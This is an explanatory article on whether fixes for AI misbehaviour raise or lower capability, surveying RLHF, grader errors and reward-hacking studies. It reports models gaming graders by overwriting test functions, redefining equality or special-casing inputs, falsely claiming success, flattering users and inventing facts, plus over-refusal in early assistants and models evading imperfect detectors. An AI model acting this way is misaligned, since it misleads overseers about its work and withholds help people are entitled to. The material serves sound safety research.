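# Remedies for AI model misbehaviour that also improve capability: how often safety and performance align

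## What does it mean for a safety fix to cost or improve performance?

Misbehaviour in an AI model is behaviour that its developer did not intend and would correct, such as cheating on a task, flattering the user, deceiving, or acting beyond its authority. Developers mostly correct it with further training, which rarely changes only the targeted behaviour. The model may then do its ordinary work worse, about as well, or better. Published measurements of this effect go back to at least 2021, but they are hard to compare because researchers have used "performance" to mean several different quantities and have measured the change from different starting points.

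A language model can learn to program by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. Each task comes with an environment, which consists of the problem, the files and tools the model may use, and a grader, which is the program, test suite or second model that scores the attempt. For programming, the grader usually runs tests and gives reward if they pass. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a verifiable reward, meaning that a simple deterministic function computes it without a large model as judge. Such a reward is objective, but a model can exploit anything the function fails to check. For example, if the model's code runs in the same program as the tests, it can replace the function that runs them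 with one that always reports success, and so earn full reward without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward by a route the developer did not intend. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper, introduces such an environment, in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to exploit tests that it could overwrite.

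A developer who notices the tampering can protect the tests, for instance by running them in a separate process that the model's code cannot reach, so that only working code earns the reward. This is a root-cause fix, meaning that it corrects whatever in training produced the misbehaviour, such as an exposed test suite in this case, or a faulty reward or dataset in others. The developer can instead leave the tests exposed, run a detector over every attempt, and take reward away when it finds a replaced test. Another option is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case examples of honest solutions. Penalties and fine-tuning of this sort are symptom-level fixes, which suppress the visible behaviour but leave its source in place.

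The distinction between root-cause and symptom-level fixes is less clear when the detector is very good, since tampering would be worthless if every tampered attempt were caught. But real detectors miss some. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds one time in twenty, the detector misses one tampered attempt in ten, and a caught attempt gets no reward. Tampering still gets twice as much reward on average as honest work, so training still favours it.

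### The alignment tax and its baseline

Protecting the tests may change how well the model programs, and so may punishing the tampering. Capability means how well a model does tasks as intended, as distinct from the score that a grader gives it. The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses to a safety fix. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction, with a suite of general tests standing in for capability:

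alignment tax = capability before the fix − capability after the fix

A positive tax is a loss of performance. A model that scores 70 before the fix and 67 after it has a tax of 3 points, while a model that goes from 70 to 74 has a tax of −4, which is a gain. The tax is measured in the test's own units, so 3 points on a reading test and 3 points on a programming test are not comparable. Some writers use the term more broadly for every extra cost of building the safer system, including staff time, human labels and computing. A fix can be expensive in that broad sense and still have a negative tax under the formula.

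A fix that raises the safety measure may also raise capability, leave it unchanged or lower it. If both measures rise, the fix is a joint improvement. When capability appears unchanged, often the test was just too small or too noisy to show a difference. If capability falls, the developer has to decide how large a drop to accept. The developer can set that limit in advance with a capability gate, a rule that rejects a safety method if capability scores drop by more than a set margin. Passing the gate isn't evidence that capability improved, because a method that lowers scores by slightly less than the margin also passes.

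Whether a safety fix appears to raise or lower performance depends on which model it is compared with. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of programming problems, then 26% after a month of RL that includes a safety fix. Measured against the original model, the tax is −6 points, so the fix appears to improve performance. But the same month of RL without the fix might have brought the model to 30%, and measured against that model, the tax is +4 points. A model given the same amount of training without the fix being tested is called a compute-matched baseline. Both figures are correct, but the −6 is relevant to a user deciding whether to switch to the new model, and the +4 to a developer deciding whether to keep the fix.

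A matched baseline requires at least one more training run. In a 2026 study of beneficial traits, OpenAI trained one model on mostly standard RL data with a small share of data meant to teach those traits, and compared it with models that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL compute. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on three models that differed in an intermediate stage of training, then went through the same later training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. After that, they showed no significant difference in general capability on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or on CodeForces programming problems. Because their later training was the same, any difference in their behaviour could be traced to the intermediate stage.

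### Ability, score and usefulness

A fix can also move ability, benchmark score and usefulness in different directions. Suppose the model in the tampering example faces 100 problems, solves 40 honestly, and passes 50 more by tampering with the tests. The developer protects the tests and retrains the model, which now solves 45 honestly. Its reported score has fallen from 90 to 45, even though its ability has improved. The tax calculated from reported scores would be +45, but the true figure is −5.

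Developers should measure performance on problems where tampering is impossible, preferably using a held-out benchmark, a test they use neither in training nor in choosing the method. Even then, the score measures ability only indirectly, because it also depends on the wording of the question, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and how strictly the grader judges the answer's format.

A model's usefulness depends on which tasks people bring to it and whether it will do them. Ability tests can miss a loss of usefulness, and the clearest example is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that answers a chemistry student with a warning may know as much chemistry as it did before the safety fix, and may score the same on a multiple-choice test.

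### Early measurements, 2021 to 2023

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions to make models helpful, honest and harmless did not compromise the performance of large models. Heavier training had more mixed results. Most of the evidence from 2022 concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and RL trains the original model to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

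In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next word of a text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But plain RLHF lowered scores on several academic benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common-sense completion of a passage) and a French-to-English translation set. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an alignment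 tax.

They reduced it by changing what training optimised. In words, the objective became:

predicted preference − β × (drift from the model before RL) + γ × (log-probability of the original pretraining text)

Plain RLHF sets γ to zero. When γ is above zero, the model also trains on general text like its original training data while it learns to produce answers the contractors prefer. This reduced the performance losses on every dataset, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. The contractors' preferences barely changed. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of raising β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Predicted preference fell significantly, and performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This suggests that recovering the lost skills required more training on general text,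 and that raising β was no substitute. Sun and colleagues list such training as one of the two common ways to limit the alignment tax, and note that it requires more computation.

InstructGPT's losses on academic benchmarks were real, but those benchmarks were a poor guide to usefulness. Classification and question answering, which academic benchmarks tend to test, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, using roughly a million examples from each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these two models 78% and 79% of the time. The safety improvement was also narrow. Training put helpfulness first even when a request was harmful, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic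 than GPT-3's.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. Crowdworkers collected two sets of comparisons, one from requests for help and one from attempts to provoke harmful answers. The team then tested models of many sizes on seven question-answering and text-completion benchmarks. Small models lost capability across a wide variety of tests, a loss that Bai and colleagues call "severe". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their counterparts without feedback training when the prompt held only the question, and equally well when it also held worked examples. One reading is that the feedback training made existing ability easier to reach but added little to it, since worked examples closed the gap. Bai and colleagues also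 ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses the model on behaviour it already has.

The split by size may partly reflect the human feedback, which came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so may have suited large models better. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, so the improvement with size may be less abrupt than it looks. Consistent with the gains in the large models, RLHF on ordinary conversation improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code. Bai and colleagues presume this is because the models followed instructions better.

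Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness and helpfulness conflicted. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one did worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Larger reward models handled the conflict better: when the weight on harmlessness was increased tenfold, a 13-million-parameter model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, and the 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%. Early in the project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this "greatly limited these models' utility", and traced the problem to their data. A flat refusal scores well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, and because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two answers, the data never showed what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training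 on more requests for help partly fixed the problem. They planned to improve the data itself later by having crowdworkers pick the best answer.

Both RLHF papers measured their benchmark gains and losses against the raw model. That comparison is nearly fair in terms of compute, since InstructGPT's final training run took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But a raw model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so some of the gain comes from a skill that a developer could teach with no safety aim. A model given the same feedback training for helpfulness alone would be a closer match. Bai and colleagues trained such models and found them far easier to provoke into harmful answers, but their main benchmark comparison is with the raw models.

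An early claim that a safety method can also improve performance came from OpenAI. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision labels only the final result, while process supervision labels each step up to the first mistake, which shows the reward model where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels from human raters. They scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct, then used the reward model to pick the best of many solutions written by a fixed model. The solutions chosen with process supervision were right on 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On recent school and competition exams, which the underlying model could not have seen, process supervision reached 72.9% and outcome supervision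 63.8%.

The two large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical sets of solutions, using the large process-trained model as the labeller. Process supervision again did better, even against a stronger form of outcome supervision in which the labeller marked down right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The researchers concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" because it picks better answers and is, in their view, inherently safer, since it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

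That differs from the quantity in the formula, because the baseline was a rival training method and there was no misbehaving model before the fix to compare with. Lightman and colleagues also did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the capability gain comes from choosing among its answers. They inferred the safety gain from what such training would encourage and did not measure it. They thought the sign of the tax mattered because developers under pressure to release the most capable model will avoid safety methods that reduce capability and may adopt one that increases it. They left open whether the result holds outside mathematics.

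## Why would removing a misbehaviour make a model better at its task?

Removing a misbehaviour can raise capability only if the misbehaviour, or whatever caused it, was holding capability back. There are at least four ways this could happen. A faulty reward may teach a model to cheat when it could have been learning to solve problems. Tasks that reject correct work may teach bad habits and waste training. Some misbehaviour, such as ignoring evidence, is itself poor work. Training may also shift a general disposition that affects both how honest and how careful the model is. Most experiments so far concern faulty rewards, and their results are mixed.

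### When cheating earns the same reward as solving

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same problem:

learning signal = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Standard GRPO also divides the signal by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign.

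For example, a model might make a group of eight attempts at a programming problem, earning a reward of 1 for each attempt the grader passes and 0 for each of the others. Two attempts solve the problem, three cheat by tampering with the tests, and three fail. The average reward is 5/8 under a faulty grader that passes both the solutions and the cheats, and 2/8 under a repaired grader that passes only the solutions.

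| Attempts | Signal with faulty grader | Signal with repaired grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 solutions | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| 3 cheats | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 3 failures | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The repair doubles the signal for solving the task and makes the signal for cheating negative. In standard GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the repair raises the signal for solving from about 0.77 to 1.73.

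Solving still gets a positive signal with the faulty grader, so skill and cheating can grow together for a while. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which exploits often appeared alongside real improvement at the task. But cheating may eventually displace solving. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of GRPO to show that when several kinds of attempt earn the same reward, the kind that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. In this example, cheating starts ahead by three attempts to two. Once all eight attempts cheat, the average reward is 1, every signal is zero, and the model stops learning from the problem.

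Repairing the grader doesn't improve skill on problems the model never solves. If three attempts cheat and five fail, the repaired grader gives all eight a reward of 0, so training stops strengthening the cheating but again has no signal to learn from. As Rad and colleagues point out, this kind of RL can only amplify solutions that the model already produces occasionally. A late repair can fail for the same reason, because the model may by then cheat on every attempt and produce no real solutions to reward. If this mechanism explains the gains, they should be largest on problems the model sometimes solves, and they should appear relative to a baseline trained with the faulty grader and the same amount of compute.

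In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a faulty reward can do. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using either an exact grader or one with a deliberate flaw. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model got right in a single attempt.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
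|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The grader that accepted near misses caused the zero-signal problem from the worked example. By about step 50 it was rewarding almost every attempt, so the models had little left to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because models rewarded for "Certainly" added the word to mostly sound reasoning, while those rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code and invent its output, which ruined their arithmetic.

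A flaw in the grader does no harm if the model never triggers it. Egashira and colleagues trained a Qwen model that already followed instructions, and it never triggered the flaw because it never wrote "python" during training. It learned about as well as with an exact grader, so repairing the flaw would have gained nothing.

They also tried a partial repair, using the exact grader on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. Using the exact grader on one step in ten recovered most of the accuracy lost to the milder flaws, while the "python" flaw needed one in two. In most cases the models kept the habit that the flawed grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the partial repair restored capability without removing the misbehaviour.

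### Reward errors that do little harm

Random errors did much less damage in these experiments, because a model cannot learn to trigger them. Rad and colleagues summarise a grader that errs at random with one number:

J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

A grader that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. In their model, accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. A positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy, so repairing such a grader would only save training time. Developers have limited training time, however, and OLMo3-7B, trained with a grader that rejected half of its correct answers, was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

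Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing a group's results also reverses its learning signals, so reversing 20% of groups leaves the average signal at 60% of its original strength (80% pointing the right way minus 20% pointing the wrong way). The model's score stayed within about 1 percentage point of clean training at reversal rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, and the data at 20% are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. When a small language model replaced the tests as grader, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean training, but that comparison rests on a single run.

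A developer who knows how often a grader errs in each direction may be able to compensate without repairing the grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a grader randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. Adjusting the training for those rates kept average results across six mathematics benchmarks close to those from training without grader errors.

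A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the errors in real test suites are not random. They are also not always easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or about 105 generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang preregistered the main comparisons.

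The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. An audit found real bugs in about 48% of the programs they had wrongly accepted. Yet on problems kept out of training, the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead, and the data ruled out a lead of more than about 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

This counts against the idea that repairing a reward generally improves capability. The likely reason is that the model was not learning to cheat, since wrong programs passed about as often at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang limits the finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so a larger model or a longer run might learn to exploit weak tests.

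In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader error and concluded that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. That explains why the "python" flaw did so much damage and weak unit tests did almost none. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

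Some reward errors may even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that training can get stuck on mediocre answers if the model already produces them often. A grader that wrongly gives those answers a low reward can steer the model towards better ones. For the same reason, partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests can slow learning if the model writes half-working programs much more often than working ones. The proof concerns a simplified model with a single prompt, and controlled experiments support it. Making a reward more accurate therefore doesn't always speed up learning.

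### Improvement despite wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Since random rewards carry no information about correctness, a rise in capability after a reward repair may have little to do with the repair.

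Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the limit that the training algorithm, GRPO, places on how far each update can move the model. They argue that this limit favours behaviour that was already common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned in code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. After training with uninformative rewards, it did so in over 90%, and it seems to do better when it reasons this way. The same rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

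Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, while random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised shortcuts.

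*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) places more weight on what the model can already do, arguing that if a prompt already elicits useful behaviour, some random updates will reinforce it. In one experiment, the training input was a string of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with it. The cause is still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

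Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on incorrect answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those answers and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed the correct ones and retrained the same model, which then did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than a model trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

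A higher score after a repair is weak evidence on its own that the repair caused the gain, because almost any further training may bring out skills that the model already had. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train comparison models with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. Gains from random rewards don't show that exploitable rewards are harmless, because a random reward doesn't favour cheating over solving and so gives the model nothing to exploit.

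### When a task rejects correct work

Graders also sometimes reject correct answers, and a model may then adopt strange habits to get them accepted. As an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues built a grader that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive words that fooled the automatic language detector. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but later than with an exact grader. Repairing this grader would remove the unwanted habits and improve capability mostly by making learning faster.

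A task that no honest attempt can pass is worse. If one attempt in eight passes by cheating, the average reward is 1/8, so that attempt gets a signal of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, including any that correctly reported that the task was impossible. A correct solution in the earlier example got only +0.75 with the repaired grader, so a single broken task can reinforce cheating more strongly than a sound task reinforces a correct solution. If no attempt cheats, all the signals are zero and the computing is wasted.

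*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks like these, with tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others redefined the equality operator so every comparison returned true, wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests, or counted calls to a function and changed its output accordingly. The benchmark measures finished models, so it doesn't show that broken training tasks caused the cheating, but an RL grader that checked only whether the tests passed would have rewarded all of it.

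Developers also create broken tasks by accident. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which evaluates models on ImpossibleBench, excluded 120 of 696 altered software-engineering tasks because their test files had unintended faults, such as code that would not compile. Ordinary mathematics graders also make errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. In related work, accepting the wrongly rejected answers during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

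Zhu and Kang report the largest gains from repairing tasks. They checked 600 training examples by hand from a dataset that teaches models to turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A wrong reference query can cause both correct work to be rejected and incorrect work to be rewarded, so the gain may come from fixing either error. The comparison measured only accuracy. To show a joint improvement, a study would also have to find that the model trained on corrected tasks cheats less.

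### When the misbehaviour is itself poor work

Sometimes the misbehaviour is itself a failure at the task, so no theory of training is needed to explain why removing it helps. A model that ignores an error message, invents a source or disregards part of its instructions has done the task badly. InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up information, described above, is an improvement of this kind, because invented facts make a summary worse.

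In one experiment described by IBM Research, models wrote summaries and earned reward for using the same words as a reference text. The more capable models learned to score higher with summaries that were less coherent and less useful. Rewarding what readers need would both correct this misbehaviour and improve the summaries.

Another of the experiments shows that removing a misbehaviour doesn't always make a model better at its task. Models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were correct, with only occasional audits. They learned to claim success whether or not they were right. Correcting this makes the reports honest, which is valuable to users, but can leave the answers no better or worse than before.

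Some misbehaviour helps with the task. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space may delete another person's files. Once it stays within its authority, it will free less space or have to stop and ask, so its completion rate will fall even though its conduct has improved.

The possible gain also depends on how often the misbehaviour causes the model to fail. If a model ignores relevant evidence in 10% of its tasks, and would have failed half of those anyway, then fixing this can raise its success rate by at most 5 percentage points. The gain should be concentrated in those tasks, so a rise across unrelated tasks would need another explanation.

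### When training shifts a general disposition

One possible explanation is that training changes the model's persona, a stable, character-like pattern of behaviour that carries over between different kinds of task. If honesty and care belong to the same persona, training a model not to fake test results might also make it check its arithmetic or read instructions more closely. The strongest evidence for this would be an improvement over a baseline trained with the same amount of compute, on tasks that differ from the training tasks in both subject and grader.

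The evidence that misbehaviour spreads is stronger than the evidence that care does. IBM Research reports that exploits learned in one setting carried over to new tasks and helped models discover other exploits faster. A second model also picked up the exploits when researchers fine-tuned it on the first model's outputs. These results could reflect a change in disposition, but they could also reflect a change in skill, since a model that has learned one way to fool a grader may just know more about fooling graders. If only its skill has changed, removing the exploits would not make the model more careful.

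*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests models trained to have a particular character. The prompt tells them to report contradictory tests and not to modify them. A model that knows how to cheat but has no inclination to should report the problem. The evaluation also records how many of the original, solvable tasks each model completes, so changes in cheating and in capability can be compared directly.

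Even a real change in disposition might not raise capability scores. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, described above, science and programming scores did not differ significantly. Being careful probably matters less on short multiple-choice questions than on long tasks where the model has to check its own work, so tests of this mechanism should include long tasks.

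## What do remedies for reward hacking do to task performance?

If a model learns less about solving problems when it can earn reward by cheating, closing the loophole should make it both more honest and more capable. To test this, researchers need a task with a loophole that they can open or close while changing almost nothing else. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a programming task of this kind and used it to compare several remedies.

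### The same problems with and without a loophole

The three researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The grader checks each answer by calling `run_tests`, a function the model can overwrite when the loophole is open, as in the tampering example above. The prompt includes the function's name but no hint that the model can replace it. Passing the tests earns 3 points of reward, and correctly formatted code earns another 0.5 whether or not it works. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones.

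Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run with the loophole open, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. Towards the end of some runs, hacks without a solution replaced these correct answers, so the model was starting to solve problems less often. This is expected from the learning-signal example above, because a solution received no more reward than a hack.

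When the researchers closed the loophole before training, the hacking rate stayed at about 0%. They used the model trained with this root-cause fix as the baseline for every other remedy. To measure capability, they gave each model 113 unseen problems with the loophole closed. The untrained model solved about 12% of them.

They then left the loophole open and added a detector. In some runs they applied a penalty of 3 points to any answer the detector flagged as a hack. In others they used screening, which removes flagged answers from training. When the detector was always right, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either remedy also solved significantly more problems than the baseline.

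That last result surprised the researchers. They suggest that the baseline model may have been attempting something like hacking even with no loophole, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. A better reward is unlikely to explain the result, at least for the penalty. With a perfect detector, a hack earns 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, the same as a failed answer when the loophole is closed, so both models learned from almost the same rewards. Only the open-loophole prompt mentioned the test function, which might have made some difference.

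Luck is another possible explanation, because each remedy had just three training runs and the significance test, which compared average scores problem by problem, did not fully allow for differences between runs. The later conference paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, claims only that the best remedies performed comparably to training without a loophole, which is probably the safer reading. A developer with a perfect detector could simply use it to repair the grader, so imperfect detectors are the more practical test.

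### Detectors that make mistakes

*Steering RL Training* also tests two realistic detectors. The first, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right only about 80% of the time during training with the penalty, yet it prevented hacking in all three runs. With screening, models still learned to hack in a third of runs. The second detector, a language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5), was right about half the time. It caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, so the penalty still gave some protection, but with screening, models learned to hack in two thirds of runs. Models trained with the judge also learned significantly less programming than those trained with the probe or the perfect detector.

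More accurate detectors generally left the model better at programming. The correlation between detector accuracy and final performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so a mistaken penalty discourages even the good code in an honest answer, while mistaken screening only discards the answer. At the same detector accuracy, screening left performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did (plausible range 0.3 to 4.3), but penalties were better at preventing hacking.

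When the researchers made the perfect detector wrong 10% of the time, one run in three learned to hack despite the penalty. Nine hacks in ten then earned 0.5 points and the tenth earned the full 3.5:

average reward for a hack = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest answer that fails usually scores 0.5, so hacking still scored higher than failing honestly. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average score for hacking to −0.1, but it would also increase the penalty for honest answers flagged by mistake.

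Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less favourable results in a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They doubled the training length on the programming problems and ran each experiment ten times. With a penalty and an ordinary probe or judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Models trained with the judge were slightly better at programming than the untrained model but far worse than the model trained without the loophole. Those trained with the probe were slightly worse than the untrained model.

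The earlier probe probably did better because the researchers had trained it on examples of this loophole, while the ordinary probe in the follow-up was trained only on other kinds of data. When they trained a new probe on hacks from this environment, it suppressed hacking again. That helps developers who already know what the hack looks like, but they could often repair the environment instead.

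A detector's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked. A simulated detector that was right only 70% or 90% of the time, with random mistakes, matched or beat the real detectors on both hacking and performance. As with the random reward errors described earlier, the model had no pattern to exploit. Four language-model judges had similar accuracy before training, but models trained with the more capable judges tended to hack less and program better. The final success rate was 19.4% with GLM 5.1 as judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

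Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more, but could seriously damage task performance. In one set-up, where the penalty rose with the detector's score for suspected hacking and had twice the usual weight, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Wong and colleagues count this collapse as a form of hacking, since the model avoided the penalty without doing the task. A developer who tracked only the rate of overwritten tests would have missed it.

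### Easier training problems

One of the more promising remedies in the follow-up was to change the mix of problems without closing the loophole. Wong and colleagues built an easier problem set of the same size as the standard one. At the start of training, the model solved 49% of the easier set and 20% of the standard set. With no detector, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard set, compared with 60% of runs on the easier set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set.

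Training on easier problems also improved capability. Even among runs that learned to hack, those given easier problems later solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps made little difference to the hacking, so the easier problems had not merely delayed it.

The rewards help to explain why. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time, and the model solves a problem honestly with probability p. If the detector flags one honest answer in ten by mistake, the averages are:

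honest attempt: p × 3.2 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 3p

hack: 0.8

With a detector, an honest attempt earns more than a hack on average only if the model solves the problem more than 20% of the time, so the model still has an incentive to cheat on harder problems. At a success rate of 35%, about where the model was when hacking took off, an honest attempt earns an average of 1.25. Without a detector, a hack always earns full reward, but on an easy problem most other attempts in the group do too, so GRPO barely strengthens the hack. Training on easier problems is a limited remedy, since a developer who wants a model to solve hard problems eventually has to train it on some.

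The follow-up combined easier problems with better detectors in two other environments, one of which simulates medical advice. In that environment, the model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's suggestion, so it learns to flatter patients. An improved judge cut this hacking by 23.2 percentage points compared with training without a detector, without lowering performance. An improved probe cut it by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2 points.

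In the other environment, the model writes short biographies and earns reward partly for the number of facts, so it learns to invent them. The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only about 9. Across the study, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance, and that detectors cannot replace careful environment design.

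All of these figures come from one small model, Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. When the researchers fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised to the new exploits much more readily than Qwen models did. A remedy that works on Qwen3-4B may therefore have stronger hacking tendencies to overcome in other model families.

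### Repairing environments at Anthropic

Outside a benchmark, developers do not know in advance where the loopholes are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company looked for them in the training environments for its Claude models. Anthropic published it on 31 August, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

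In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing code comments to "the reviewer", even on tasks that did not mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, so a safety measure was itself causing misbehaviour. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned these habits.

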